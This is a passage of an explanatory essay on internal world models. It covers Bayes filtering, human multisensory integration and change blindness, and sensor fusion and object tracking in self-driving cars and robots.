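# Multisensory world models for real-time perception, and what current machines lack

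## What is an internal world model, and what must a good one do?

An internal world model is a representation that a person, animal or machine carries of its surroundings, along with a way to predict how those surroundings will change. Psychologists, roboticists and AI researchers use the idea mostly to explain how something with limited senses can act sensibly in a world it only partly perceives. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik's *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), which proposed that an organism may carry in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions. With such a model, it can test alternatives without carrying them out and avoid dangers before they arrive.

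For Craik, a model works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter for the purpose. He called this similarity "relation-structure", and it doesn't require the model to look like the process. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like a tide but adds up oscillations of various frequencies until their sum follows the height of the tide at a given place. He expected any such model to break down somewhere, since it is a different thing from the process it imitates. But a model is cheaper, quicker and more convenient than the real thing, which is why the builders of the liner Queen Mary worked with one in a tank.

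### From observation to belief

A car is moving down a residential street when a child runs behind a parked van. A moment later, the camera shows only the van and an empty road. That picture is an observation, which is what the sensors deliver at a given moment and is always partial and noisy. The child is still there, as part of the world state, which is everything true of the surroundings at that moment, including which things there are, where they are, how they move and how they relate. No sensor delivers the world state. Hanna gives nearly the same example in *The Bayes Filter*, a set of university lecture notes on robotics, where a self-driving car cannot observe pedestrians behind other vehicles, even if it already has reason to know they are there.

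Suppose a second street has the same van and the same empty road, but no child ever appeared there. The two pictures are identical, but the car should drive at a different speed on each street. A system that chooses an action from the current picture alone has to treat both streets alike, so it will be wrong on one of them. To get both right, a system must retain information from earlier moments.

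It could carry everything, a full record of all it has sensed and done. The trouble is that the number of possible records grows exponentially with time. With one camera and one microphone that each report only yes or no, ten steps already allow more than a million different records, and no one can work out a sensible response to each. Hanna's alternative is a compact summary of whatever in the past still bears on the future. Since the summary cannot be certain, it takes the form of a belief: a probability for each possible world state, given everything observed so far. ("Belief" is a technical term here and implies nothing about a mind.)

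The Bayes filter is the textbook procedure for keeping a belief about the world up to date. It repeats two steps, the first of which is prediction. For each state the world might be in now, the filter takes the probability it gave each possible previous state, multiplies it by the chance that the world would move from that state to the current one given the action the system just took, and adds up the results.

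$$\overline{bel}(x_t)=\sum_{x_{t-1}} p(x_t \mid u_t, x_{t-1})\; bel(x_{t-1})$$

The filter then corrects its prediction by multiplying the predicted probability of each state by the probability of getting the actual observation if that state were the true one. It rescales the results so that they add up to one.

$$bel(x_t)=\eta\; g(z_t \mid x_t)\;\overline{bel}(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the world state at time $t$, $u_t$ the action, $z_t$ the observation and $\eta$ the rescaling factor. The transition model $p$ describes how the world changes, and the sensor model $g$ describes what readings each sensor tends to give in each state. Prediction generally makes the belief less certain, and correction generally makes it more certain. The result is exactly the same as applying Bayes' rule to the whole record at once, but the work per step does not grow with the length of the record.

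The van example needs only two states, one in which the child is behind the van and one in which she has gone. Suppose the belief that she is behind it is 0.9. At each step she has a 0.2 chance of leaving unseen, and for simplicity we assume she does not come back.

| Step | Calculation | Behind the van | Gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Prediction: 0.2 chance that she left | 0.90 × 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
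| Camera shows no child: probability 1 if she is behind the van, 0.5 if she has gone | 0.72 × 1 against 0.28 × 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Microphone picks up a voice from there: probability 0.6 if she is behind the van, 0.1 if she has gone | 0.84 × 0.6 against 0.16 × 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

In the third row, a picture with no child in it raises the probability that she is behind the van, because if she had left, the camera would have had an even chance of catching her in the open. The voice from behind the van is stronger evidence than the picture, since it is six times as probable if she is there as if she is not. Silence would have lowered the probability from 0.84 to about 0.70.

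### Seven requirements

This small example is enough to show what a good internal world model must do. Each of the seven requirements below comes with a test.

1. Persistence. *Does a thing stay in the estimate, in the right place, once no sensor picks it up?* Psychologists call this object permanence. In the filter it comes from carrying the old belief into the new one. If the camera goes on showing an empty road and there is no microphone, the belief that the child is behind the van sinks only slowly, and levels off at 0.75. It does not drop to zero at the first empty frame.

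2. Relations. *If the same things stand in a different arrangement, does the estimate differ accordingly?* "Behind the van" is a relation, between the child, the van and the car's line of sight. If the van pulls away she is standing in the open without having moved at all. A list of objects with a label on each ("van", "child") would miss this. The formula does not help here either, because it works on whatever the designer or the training process has put into $x$, and relations may or may not be among it.

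3. Change. *After a run of events, is the estimate right for the scene as it now stands?* Suppose a second child joins the first, then one of them comes out on the far side. How many are behind the van? The answer depends on registering each event, and since every belief starts from the one before it, a missed event spoils all the later figures until some observation happens to correct them. Updating event by event in this way is state tracking.

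4. Uncertainty. *Of the things to which the system gives a probability of 0.8, do about eight in ten turn out to be so?* A best guess is not enough. If the belief in a child behind the van were only 0.3, the likeliest state would be that nobody is there, and a careful driver would slow down all the same. The probabilities also have to be honest ones. If there is a playground next door, so that the chance of a stray voice is 0.5 and not 0.1, the last row of the table should read 0.86. A filter with the wrong sensor model would go on reporting 0.97.

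5. Several senses. *Does a second sense bring the estimate closer to the truth, and does the estimate survive when one sense fails or contradicts another?* In the example each sense contributes one multiplication, and researchers describe the way people combine sight and touch in similar terms. The multiplication is only valid if the senses err independently. Two microphones that pick up the same voice are not two pieces of evidence, and counting them as two would push the belief from 0.97 to above 0.99 for no good reason. Sensors also report at different rates, so the corrections arrive out of step with one another.

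6. Timeliness. *Is the estimate ready while there is still time to act on it?* Say it takes the system three further steps to work out the 0.97. By then the child has had three more chances to leave, and without fresh evidence the correct figure is about 0.50. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers nearly 14 metres in a second, so the delay between an event and the response to it, the latency, matters as much as the accuracy.

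7. Effects of one's own actions. *Before acting, can the system predict how the outcome would differ between one action and another?* This is the $u_t$ in the prediction step, and the technical name is action-conditioned prediction. Braking changes where the car will be. Sounding the horn may change what the child does. Steering towards the middle of the road changes what the camera can pick up, which is a reason for doing it even though it brings the car no closer to where it is going. Doing nothing counts as an action as well.

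The sixth requirement, speed, is the only one that doesn't appear in the formula. The answer is equally correct whether it takes a millisecond or a week to compute. Hanna's notes warn that the exact filter may be too slow for real-time use, because the prediction step sums over every possible state and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects. Twenty road users who could each be in one of ten places already make 10 to the power of 20 combinations. Tracking software in cars and robots therefore uses approximations, which are faster but lose some accuracy or can't represent some kinds of uncertainty.

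The filter also assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to the next one (the Markov assumption), which Hanna considers unlikely to hold in practice. It needs accurate transition and sensor models as well. In the van example, the values 0.2 and 0.5 were simply given, but a real system has to get such numbers from engineers or learn them from data. If the numbers are inaccurate, the filter's beliefs will be too, even if it runs perfectly.

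This list omits an arguable eighth requirement, that the system should notice when its predictions keep failing and repair the model itself, because the system must use the model it already has in the second or two before the car reaches the van. The filter updates its estimate of the child's state but not its model of how children behave. Such repair matters a great deal over weeks of operation. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) puts something like it at the top of three levels of capability. The first level is local prediction, the second is simulation good enough to base decisions on, and the third is revision in the light of evidence.

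### Situation awareness

Researchers who study pilots and control-room operators arrived at a similar list. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the elements in the environment, understanding how they fit together, and predicting their future status. In the street example, the driver perceives the van, the child and the road at the first level. At the second, the driver understands that the child is behind the van and that the car is about to pass it. At the third, the driver anticipates that the child may step out.

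In *Reinforcement Learning Meets Cognitive Situation Management*, Salfinger compares these levels with the JDL data fusion model, which engineers developed for machines, and finds them strikingly similar. The JDL model starts from raw sensor measurements (level 0) and fuses them into estimates of objects (level 1). Level 2 estimates the relations between the objects, and level 3 estimates their future states and likely impact. Two communities working on different problems both put relations between perceiving objects and predicting what they will do, which is some reason to think the step is real.

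The seven requirements divide the task more finely than Endsley's three levels. Relations match her second level, and change belongs partly to the third. Persistence has no obvious place in her levels, unless "perceiving" includes keeping track of what is out of sight, which is not how most people use the word. The three levels by themselves also leave out uncertainty, combining the senses, and the time it all takes. Endsley's model puts decisions after awareness, which supports them, whereas the seventh requirement is to make a projection for each possible action. The seven requirements leave out comprehension in Endsley's sense, which is understanding what the whole situation amounts to. A system could get every relation right without that understanding.

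Three levels may be enough for people, who have persistence and a tolerable sense of timing almost without effort. Machines can fail one requirement while meeting the rest. A tracker can be accurate but too late, and a model can describe a photograph very well but have no way of registering that the scene has since changed. Salfinger mentions game-playing agents that received only the last four frames of the screen. Such an agent can become very good at Atari games, but its input contains no information about anything that disappeared five frames ago without leaving a trace in the picture.

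The same review gives a reason for stating the requirements as tests of performance. When a neural network learns to act directly from sensor data, its actions are the only observable output. It may have formed an internal estimate of the situation, and good play in complicated games suggests that some networks do, but the play alone does not show what the estimate contains. Agents have also won computer games by exploiting faults in the game's physics, which can be mistaken for competence if no one checks how they won. Each test therefore needs cases in which a system without the capacity being tested would get a different result, such as the two streets with identical pictures.

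### What else "world model" means

Outside this setting, the term "world model" has several other meanings. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no universally accepted definition. A video generator may be called a world model because it produces realistic footage, even though it takes no actions as input. Some people would consider a small model that supports good planning in a simple environment too narrow to be called one. The survey instead distinguishes predictive world models, which forecast future states given actions, from generative world simulators, which produce realistic sensory data and need not support decisions.

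Yann LeCun, the computer scientist who left Meta to found AMI Labs, defines a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. He gave this definition in an April 2026 lecture, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) gives his shorter version, that a world model enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". He also called the term a buzzword in the making.

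In World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), founder Fei-Fei Li classifies systems called world models by their output. A renderer outputs observations, usually pixels for people to look at. A simulator outputs state, meaning geometry and physics that a program can compute with. A planner takes observations and a goal and outputs actions. Li illustrates a renderer's limits with a generated drone shot of a city, which may look flawless from above but fail as soon as someone tries to drive through the streets.

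Both have companies building what they define. World Labs calls the simulator the most consequential of the three, and its product Marble generates 3D environments of roughly that sort. This helps explain why there are so many definitions, though it doesn't make the taxonomy wrong.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, raises a more substantial objection. Li's categories classify what one can read out of a model but don't settle what the model itself is, since a single internal representation could yield pictures, states or actions depending on the query. The paper instead separates two older senses of the term. In the first, a world model is for understanding, and turns sensory data into a stable account of what is there and how it is related. In the second, it is for prediction, and is judged by how well it can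 simulate what happens next. The paper puts understanding first because a model that has the present situation wrong may generate plausible futures and still be useless for control.

The van example supports this. LeCun's 2026 definition starts from "the current state of the world", as if the system already had it, but the car doesn't. An earlier Meta AI account of his proposals fits the example better because it gives the world model two jobs: estimating what perception leaves out about the state of the world, and predicting plausible future states. These are close to the two steps that the Bayes filter alternates between. The competing definitions also have more in common than the dispute over the term suggests. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, sets out several of them and concludes that they share the aim of building internal representations that capture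 how an environment changes and how actions affect it.

From here on, "internal world model" means a system's own representation of the state of the world, together with a way to predict how that state will change. This covers both of the Shanghai team's meanings of the term. Of Li's three kinds, it is closest to the simulator, but a simulator can produce a street that exists nowhere, as long as the geometry and physics hold up. A car's internal world model has to represent the street the car is actually on, and keep matching it as new observations come in.

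## How do people combine their senses, and how much of the world do they hold in mind?

Someone who picks up a mug while looking at it gets two estimates of its width, one from the eyes and one from the fingers. Both are noisy, so they rarely agree exactly, but the person perceives a single width. Psychologists have worked out in some detail how people combine noisy signals into one estimate and how they cope when the signals arrive late. Other experiments suggest that people hold much less of a scene in mind than they think, which raises the question of how detailed an internal world model has to be.

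### Sight and touch

The simplest theory is that people take a weighted average and give more weight to the more reliable sense. Reliability here means one divided by the variance, which is the square of the typical error. For a height that someone both sees (V) and feels (H, for haptic), the estimate is:

$$\hat{s}=w_V\,\hat{s}_V+w_H\,\hat{s}_H,\qquad w_V=\frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2+1/\sigma_H^2},\qquad w_H=1-w_V$$

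Suppose sight has a typical error $\sigma_V$ of 1 mm and touch has a typical error $\sigma_H$ of 2 mm. Their reliabilities ($1/\sigma^2$) are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If a ridge looks 55 mm tall and feels 57 mm tall, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 57 = 55.4 mm. The variance of that estimate is $\sigma_V^2\sigma_H^2/(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_H^2)$, or 4/5, so the combined error is 0.89 mm, only a little better than sight alone. The gain is largest when the two senses are equally good, which cuts the error by about 30%.

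This way of combining the two estimates gives the smallest possible variance, as long as the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and all heights were equally likely to begin with. It multiplies evidence in the same way as the Bayes filter, applied to bell curves.

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people do this. Four observers judged the height of a simulated ridge about 55 mm tall. They saw it as a stereoscopic image made of dots and felt it through two motorised devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger. To make sight less reliable, the experimenters scattered the dots in depth, at four levels of noise from 0 to 200% of the ridge's depth.

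The experimenters first measured each sense alone. Observers using touch needed a height difference of about 8.5% to pick out the taller of two ridges 84% of the time. Observers using sight needed about 4% with no visual noise and 20% with the most. These thresholds are proportional to the typical errors, so we can put them into the formula to predict that sight should have a weight of about 0.82 without noise and 0.15 at the highest noise level.

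Then the observers saw and felt a ridge at the same time, and the experimenters made the two heights differ by up to 6 mm. The weights can be calculated from which ridges people judged equally tall. For example, if a ridge that is 58 mm to the eye and 52 mm to the fingers seems as tall as one that is 57 mm to both, sight has a weight of five-sixths. The measured weights for sight fell as the noise rose and stayed close to the predictions. Observers also distinguished heights better with both senses than with either one alone, by about the amount the formula predicts.

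The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, and people saw and felt each ridge for only a second, so they must have adjusted the weights within that second. None of them noticed that sight and touch disagreed.

This result helps explain why sight dominates touch in some tasks but not others. In a 1964 experiment, people grasped a square while looking at it through a lens that made it look like a rectangle, and the shape they perceived almost entirely matched what they saw. When people judge the roughness of a surface, though, touch counts about as much as sight. On the weighted-average account, sight dominates only where it is much more precise, and people have no general preference for it.

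People don't have to calculate variances either. Ernst and Banks suggest a population of neurons that each respond most to a particular height. A clear image would produce a narrow peak of activity across these neurons, and a noisy image would produce a broad one. Multiplying the visual and haptic patterns point by point would then put the combined peak closer to the narrower peak. Four observers is a small sample, but Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) cite another experiment that also found nearly optimal combination. In both experiments, what people saw and what they felt were in the same place.

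### One source or two?

Averaging only makes sense if both signals come from the same source. *Audiovisual simultaneity windows reflect temporal sensory uncertainty* (Cary, Lahdesmaki and Badde, 2024) gives the example of watching a character's lips move on television while your partner is talking to you. The average of those two positions is somewhere in the middle of the room, where nobody is speaking. The ridge experiment avoided this problem because the seen and felt heights never differed by more than 11%. Ernst and Banks thought people might start to disregard one of the senses if the gap were larger.

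Ventriloquists depend on people getting this wrong. The puppet's mouth moves in time with the words, and the audience hears the voice as coming from the puppet. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, proposed that people estimate the probability that a sight and a sound have the same source, and combine them accordingly. That probability depends on how often sights and sounds that occur together share a source, and on how far apart they seem to be, given how imprecise eyes and ears are. The best estimate of where the sound came from is then a mixture:

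$$\hat{s}_A=P\,\hat{s}_{\text{one source}}+(1-P)\,\hat{s}_{\text{two sources}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability of a shared source. The one-source estimate is the weighted average of sight and sound, and the two-source estimate uses the sound alone.

In their data the typical error was about 2 degrees for sight and 9 degrees for hearing, which gives sight a weight of 0.95 if the two share a source. Suppose a flash appears straight ahead and a noise seems to come from 10 degrees to the right. With one source, the noise probably came from about 0.5 degrees. With two, it came from 10. Someone who thinks the two possibilities equally likely should answer 5.3 degrees. Now suppose the noise seems to come from 30 degrees, and the probability of a shared source drops to 0.05. The answer becomes 28.6 degrees. So the flash shifts the noise by nearly 5 degrees in the first case and by less than 1.5 in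 the second. Always averaging would have shifted it by more than 28. (The probabilities are made up for illustration, and the sum leaves out people's tendency to guess straight ahead, which the full model includes.)

The experiment was a simplified version of ventriloquism. On each trial, nineteen people wearing headphones saw a small pattern flash on a screen for 35 milliseconds, heard a burst of noise, or both. The flash appeared at one of five positions between 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right of center, and the noise seemed to come from one of the same five positions. When both occurred, they occurred at the same time. People then pressed one button to report where they had seen the flash and another to report where they had heard the noise.

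With four adjustable numbers, the model explained 97% of the variance in how often people pressed each button. Fitted to half of the data, it explained 96% of the variance in the other half. A model that always fuses the two signals explained only 56%. A model that never combines them did much better than full fusion, but it couldn't explain why the flash shifted where people heard the noise as much as it did. The best-fitting prior probability of a shared source was 0.28, fairly close to the one trial in five on which the flash and noise really were in the same position, although participants got no feedback on their answers.

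The model also explains an odd result from an earlier experiment, in which people said on each trial whether a light and a sound had the same source. When they said no, they tended to place the sound further from the light than it really was. Körding and colleagues argue that this is a selection effect, because hearing is imprecise and people mostly report two sources when an error has made the sound seem far from the light.

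*Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a 2026 review, describes similar evidence from many later studies of humans and other primates. As the distance between signals grows, subjects shift gradually from fusing them to separating them, with partial combination in between. A model that always fuses cannot produce that pattern. To meet requirement 5, a system therefore needs both a good set of weights and a way to work out which signals belong together. A car has the same problem when its camera and radar disagree.

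### Signals that arrive late

Timing, like position, is a clue to whether a sight and a sound belong together. But even a sight and a sound from the same event usually register at different times. Light arrives almost at once, while sound travels at about 330 metres a second. The brain processes sound faster, however, taking about 10 milliseconds for sounds and 50 for sights according to *Surmising synchrony of sound and sight*. The two differences cancel out at a distance of about 13 metres. If someone claps 3 metres away, the sound registers about 30 milliseconds before the sight. At 50 metres, it registers about 110 milliseconds after.

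People tolerate some mismatch in timing between a sight and a sound, and researchers call the range they tolerate the temporal binding window. To measure it, researchers present a sight and a sound at various offsets and ask people whether the two were simultaneous. *Telerehabilitation for visual field defects with a multisensory training* uses a white ring and a tone, each lasting 30 milliseconds, at offsets of up to 400 milliseconds in either direction. *Experience with crossmodal statistics reduces the sensitivity for audio-visual temporal asynchrony* uses one common measure of the window, which is the time between the sound-first and sight-first offsets at which people answer "simultaneous" 75% of the time.

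A sight and a sound within roughly 100 milliseconds of each other can seem simultaneous, according to *Behavioral Plasticity of Audiovisual Perception*, although the figure varies a lot with the person and the task. People tend to tolerate a longer gap when the sight comes first, which fits the fact that sound from a distant event arrives after the light. They also tolerate a longer gap between sights and sounds they have learned to associate.

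A wider time window also lets in sounds that belong to something else, so it is not always better. Cary and colleagues connect the window's width to people's uncertainty about their own timing. Someone who can only judge timing to within about 50 milliseconds has no good reason to treat a 30-millisecond gap as evidence of two events. On this view, the window is another case of estimating whether two signals share a source.

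Even after the brain matches a sight to the right sound, both are out of date. Visual signals can take more than 100 milliseconds to reach the higher areas of the brain, according to *Macaque Monkeys Perceive the Flash Lag Illusion*. Without some compensation for this delay, a car approaching at 70 kilometres an hour would be 2 metres closer than it looked.

Researchers widely accept that people use prediction to compensate for sensory delays when they move. *Characteristics of Motor Resonance Predict the Pattern of Flash-Lag Effects* gives the example of sport, where a player's movements would always lag behind a fast ball without prediction. Researchers disagree about whether vision also uses prediction, so that people see a moving object where it is now rather than where it was a tenth of a second ago.

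Most of that dispute concerns the flash-lag effect. When a bar moves smoothly across a screen and a second bar flashes level with it, people see the flashed bar lagging behind the moving one. The psychologist Romi Nijhawan, who rediscovered the effect in 1994, took it as evidence of prediction. He proposed that the visual system shifts the moving bar forward along its path to make up for the delay, but can't do the same for an unexpected flash.

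*Motion Extrapolation in the Central Fovea* lists several rival explanations. Moving things may take less time to process than flashes. People may perceive the bar's average position over a certain period. Or the flash may restart the process, so that the bar's perceived position depends on what happens in the 80 milliseconds or so after the flash. This last idea is called postdiction.

The strongest evidence against Nijhawan's extrapolation account comes from experiments that change when the motion starts and stops. If the bar moves until the flash and then vanishes, the effect disappears, even though there was plenty of motion to extrapolate from. The effect remains if the bar only starts moving at the flash, with no earlier motion on which to base a prediction. Both results fit postdiction better.

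A theory based on prediction might still explain the vanishing bar, because the disappearance is new evidence that could correct the predicted position before anyone becomes aware of that position. *The Flash-Lag Effect as a Motion-Based Predictive Shift* (Khoei, Masson and Perrinet, 2017) presents a predictive Bayesian model in which the estimate of an object's position depends on a graded belief about its motion. In 2014, the review *Postdiction* had judged that none of the explanations was conclusive.

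The outcome matters less than it might seem for a system that has to act in time. Postdiction may explain what people report seeing, since a report can wait 80 milliseconds for more evidence. But a player reaching for a ball doesn't have that time, so some part of the system has to predict where the ball will be, whether or not that prediction affects what the player sees.

### How much do people notice?

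People are surprisingly bad at noticing when a scene changes. This suggests that they don't keep a complete, detailed and up-to-date model of their surroundings, even though it feels as if they do.

Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1996), in *To See Or Not To See*, showed people a photograph that alternated with an altered version in which an object had disappeared, changed colour or moved. Each picture appeared for 240 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 80 milliseconds. In one scene the railing in the background shifted position, and people took about 16 alternations on average, or more than 10 seconds, to spot it. Without the blanks, such changes were easy to see.

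A change normally produces a flicker or movement at one point in the picture, which draws attention there. The blank screen produces a flicker everywhere, so nothing marks the place that changed. In the full 1997 paper, also called *To See or not to See*, people found a change much faster when they had a verbal cue, so the change was not too faint to see. They also found it faster when it affected something they considered important to the scene. The researchers concluded that observers never form a complete, detailed representation of what they are looking at.

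The experiments may not be able to prove that. To notice a change, a person has to store the first picture, keep it through the blank, and compare it with the second. People could fail at any of these steps, so someone might have a detailed record of the railing but never compare it with the new picture. The experiments do show that people can't use such a record, if they have one, to check a whole scene for changes at a glance.

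### The world as its own model

Kevin O'Regan, one of the psychologists behind these experiments, went further in a 2001 article with the philosopher Alva Noë. They argued that to see something is to explore it while knowing how the input to the eyes will change with each movement, rather than to have a detailed picture of the world in the head. Someone holding a bottle feels a whole bottle, even though the hand touches only parts of it, because they know what they would feel if they moved their fingers up to the neck.

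In the same way, they argued, people don't need to store the details of a scene, because the scene serves as an external memory that they can consult by moving their eyes. The scene seems complete because each detail is there whenever they look for it, just as a refrigerator light seems to be always on because it is on whenever anyone opens the door.

O'Regan and Noë supported this with several kinds of experiment. In one, people searched the same display for one symbol after another, up to 350 times, and never got faster. In another, eight experienced commercial pilots landed in a flight simulator with guidance information projected onto the windscreen. Two of them failed to see a large jet on the runway either time it appeared, and landed straight through it.

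The roboticist Rodney Brooks had already made a similar case for machines in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), which described mobile robots that moved around ordinary offices without supervision or a central model of the world. Each robot ran several processes in parallel, each connecting sensing directly to action. Brooks advised treating the world as its own best model. This approach has considerable merit because a stored copy of the world has to be kept up to date and can be wrong.

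The world can serve as its own model only for things a system can sense when it needs to, and a driver can't see a child hidden behind a parked van. O'Regan and Noë pointed out that people can know about objects behind them or in a closed box without feeling that they see them. But their theory is mainly about what seeing is, and the driver needs this other kind of knowledge.

Planning raises the same difficulty, because the future can't be observed. Before overtaking, a driver has to compare what would happen if they pulled out with what would happen if they stayed in their lane, and they will see at most one of these outcomes. Brooks's robots could avoid obstacles without making such comparisons, but moving around an office is much less demanding than overtaking.

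People need memory even to look around. An eye movement takes around 150 milliseconds to begin, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 2 metres in that time. A person who had no idea where anything was would waste many such movements. In the search experiments, people searched a memorised display in their heads faster than they searched one in front of them. So they could store the display, but didn't rely on the stored version while the real one was available.

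The two sides agree on more than this suggests. People who believe in internal models can accept that the models are sparse and that much of the detail stays in the world until someone needs it. O'Regan and Noë gave a central role to knowing how sensory input would change with each movement, which is very close to action-conditioned prediction. They called this knowledge a skill and denied that it was an internal representation of the world, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a representation.

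Brooks didn't reject modelling altogether either. In *New Approaches to Robotics* he described systems in which each module does its own perceiving and modelling. *Intelligence without Representation*, a 2020 look back at his work, quotes him on critics who took him to be "advocating absolutely no representation". Neither he nor O'Regan and Noë gave a reason to think a driver can do without some lasting estimate of where the child is.

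That estimate can be very small. It needs to include the child, the van, the relation between them, a probability and some idea of what the child may do next, but not the colour of the van or the pattern of the brickwork behind it. Calling the model "rich" is therefore misleading if it suggests photographic detail. The model needs to contain the few things relevant to the next action, and people don't always choose those correctly. O'Regan and Noë thought the two pilots had probably missed the jet because they were concentrating on the landing and because a jet on the runway was so unlikely.

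## How do cars and robots combine their sensors?

A car that tracks even a few objects on the street, such as a child and a van, has to infer where they are from readings like a camera's grid of colours and a lidar's list of distances. Engineers turn such readings into a world state in two main ways, and many systems use both. One is to keep a separate record for each object and update it as readings arrive. The other is to merge the data from all the sensors into one map of the space around the machine. Some newer systems skip the readable world state and use a single network trained to go from sensor data to driving.

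### What each sensor measures

| Sensor | What it measures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour in each direction | Glare, darkness, fog, dirt on the lens; gives no direct measure of distance |
| Lidar | Distance, from the time a laser pulse takes to come back | Scatter from snow, rain and dust; distortion near very reflective signs |
| Radar | Distance and speed of approach, from radio echoes | Coarse detail; stray echoes from metal; almost no signal from sideways motion |
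| Microphones | Sounds and, with several microphones, their direction | Wind noise; echoes off buildings; many hazards are silent |
| Joint sensors | The angle of each joint in a robot's arm or leg | Slack in the gears; small errors add up along the arm |
| Force sensors | Push and twist at the wrist or fingertips | No signal before contact; drift; the arm's own weight and motion affect the reading |

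Lidar and radar send out their own signals, so they work in complete darkness. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a laser pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled to something 30 metres away and back. Radar also measures speed, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo. A camera system has to infer distance and speed from its images, but only a camera can tell a red traffic light from a green one.

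The robotaxi company Waymo uses all four types of car sensor in the table. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and a set of microphones on its sixth-generation vehicles, with a sensing range of up to 500 metres. According to Waymo (2026), the microphones often detect a siren and which way it is moving before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

Joint sensors measure the robot itself and give no direct information about the room. The robot needs them to work out where its hand is, and therefore where an object it touches is. If a camera mounted on the robot points one degree away from where the software assumes, a mug 70 centimetres away will appear 12 millimetres from its real position, which is enough to miss the handle. On a car, the same error shifts the apparent position of a pedestrian 60 metres away by about a metre, possibly from the kerb into the lane. Similarly,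 if two sensors' clocks are 50 milliseconds out of step, an object approaching at 20 metres a second will appear in two places a metre apart.

### From detections to tracks

A typical tracker repeats the same cycle many times a second. First, a neural network detects objects in the latest image or lidar scan and outputs a box for each one, with a position, a size and a label such as "cyclist". These boxes aren't linked to earlier ones, so the tracker keeps a track for each object it is following, with an estimated position and speed and the uncertainty of both.

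Next, the tracker predicts where each object should be by now and matches the new boxes to the existing tracks, a step known as data association. It rules out any box that is implausibly far from the prediction, and usually picks the set of matches with the smallest total distance. Matching the closest pair first can go wrong. Suppose the tracker predicts two cyclists at 10 and 12 metres, and the new boxes are at 11.2 and 13.5. The closest pair is the second cyclist and the first box, only 0.8 metres apart, but that leaves the first cyclist with a box 3.5 metres away. Matching them in order gives gaps of 1.2 and 1.5 metres, a total of 2.7 metres instead of 4.3.

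Each matched track then moves part of the way from its prediction towards its box. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which is the Bayes filter for beliefs shaped like bell curves. It weights the prediction and the box by their reliability, much as people appear to weight sight and touch. It also corrects the track's estimated speed, since a cyclist who is further along than predicted has probably been riding faster than estimated.

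If a track has no matching box, perhaps because a van is blocking the view, the tracker moves it forward using prediction alone and increases its uncertainty. If the track goes unmatched for too long, the tracker deletes it. A box with no matching track starts a new track, which the tracker normally confirms only after several more matches, because detectors produce false boxes.

There is no ideal time limit for deletion. At ten frames a second, a tracker that deletes after five misses will drop the child behind the van after half a second, whereas the correct belief in the earlier example never fell below 0.75. With a much longer limit, the tracker keeps listing people who left long ago, and the car may brake for them.

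Matching errors do more damage than noise because they update one object's track with another object's movements. Suppose a cyclist riding at a steady 4 metres a second disappears behind a row of parked vans at the 10-metre mark. At that moment, the detector first picks up a pedestrian standing in front of the vans at 11 metres. Her box is so close to the cyclist's predicted position that the tracker matches them. In this simplified tracker, each update moves the estimated position 60% of the way from the prediction to the box, and changes the estimated speed by 0.8 metres a second for every metre of that gap.

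| Time since last seen | Cyclist's true position | Predicted position | Matched box (the pedestrian) | Updated position | Updated speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 12 m | 12.0 m | 11 m | 11.4 m | 3.2 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 14 m | 13.0 m | 11 m | 11.8 m | 1.6 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 16 m | 12.6 m | 11 m | 11.6 m | 0.3 m/s |

After a second and a half, the tracker places the cyclist at 11.6 metres and nearly stationary, when he is really at 16 metres and still moving at full speed. It also has no track for the pedestrian. If there had been no box to match, the tracker's prediction would have been exactly right. When the cyclist comes out from behind the vans, he is too far from his track to match it, so the tracker starts a new one for him with no known speed. Real trackers make this mistake less often because they also compare sideways position, size and appearance, but crowds still give them many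 chances to make it.

The simplest way to fuse several sensors is to have each one supply boxes to the same list of tracks. If one sensor fails, the others keep supplying boxes. But each detector discards weak evidence before it can be combined with evidence from the other sensors. A faint cluster of lidar points and a blurred shape in the image might each be too weak to produce a box, even though together they would be enough to detect a pedestrian.

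### Grids and graphs

Many systems combine sensor data before deciding what the objects are, to preserve weak evidence. This requires a common frame, which for driving is often a bird's-eye view. The system divides the ground around the car into squares and stores a list of learned numbers for each one. A 100-metre by 100-metre area contains 40,000 half-metre squares.

Lidar and radar readings include a distance, so they can go straight into the right square of a grid map seen from above. A camera pixel gives only a direction. In one common method, a network estimates a probability for each possible distance along that direction and divides the pixel's information in proportion, so 70% might go to the square at 20 metres and 30% to the one at 25. A later stage of the network then finds objects in the combined grid. A map seen from above suits roads because they are mostly flat, but it compresses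 height, so a branch hanging over the road and a log lying on it end up in the same square.

An occupancy grid keeps the height by dividing space into cubes and estimating the probability that each is full. Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes developed a two-dimensional version in the 1980s for robots with sonar. When a laser pulse comes back from 30 metres, the cube at that distance becomes more likely to be full and the cubes in front of it become more likely to be empty. The estimates for the cubes behind it don't change. Unlike a list of objects, the grid can therefore distinguish empty space from space that no sensor has reached, such as the area behind a van.

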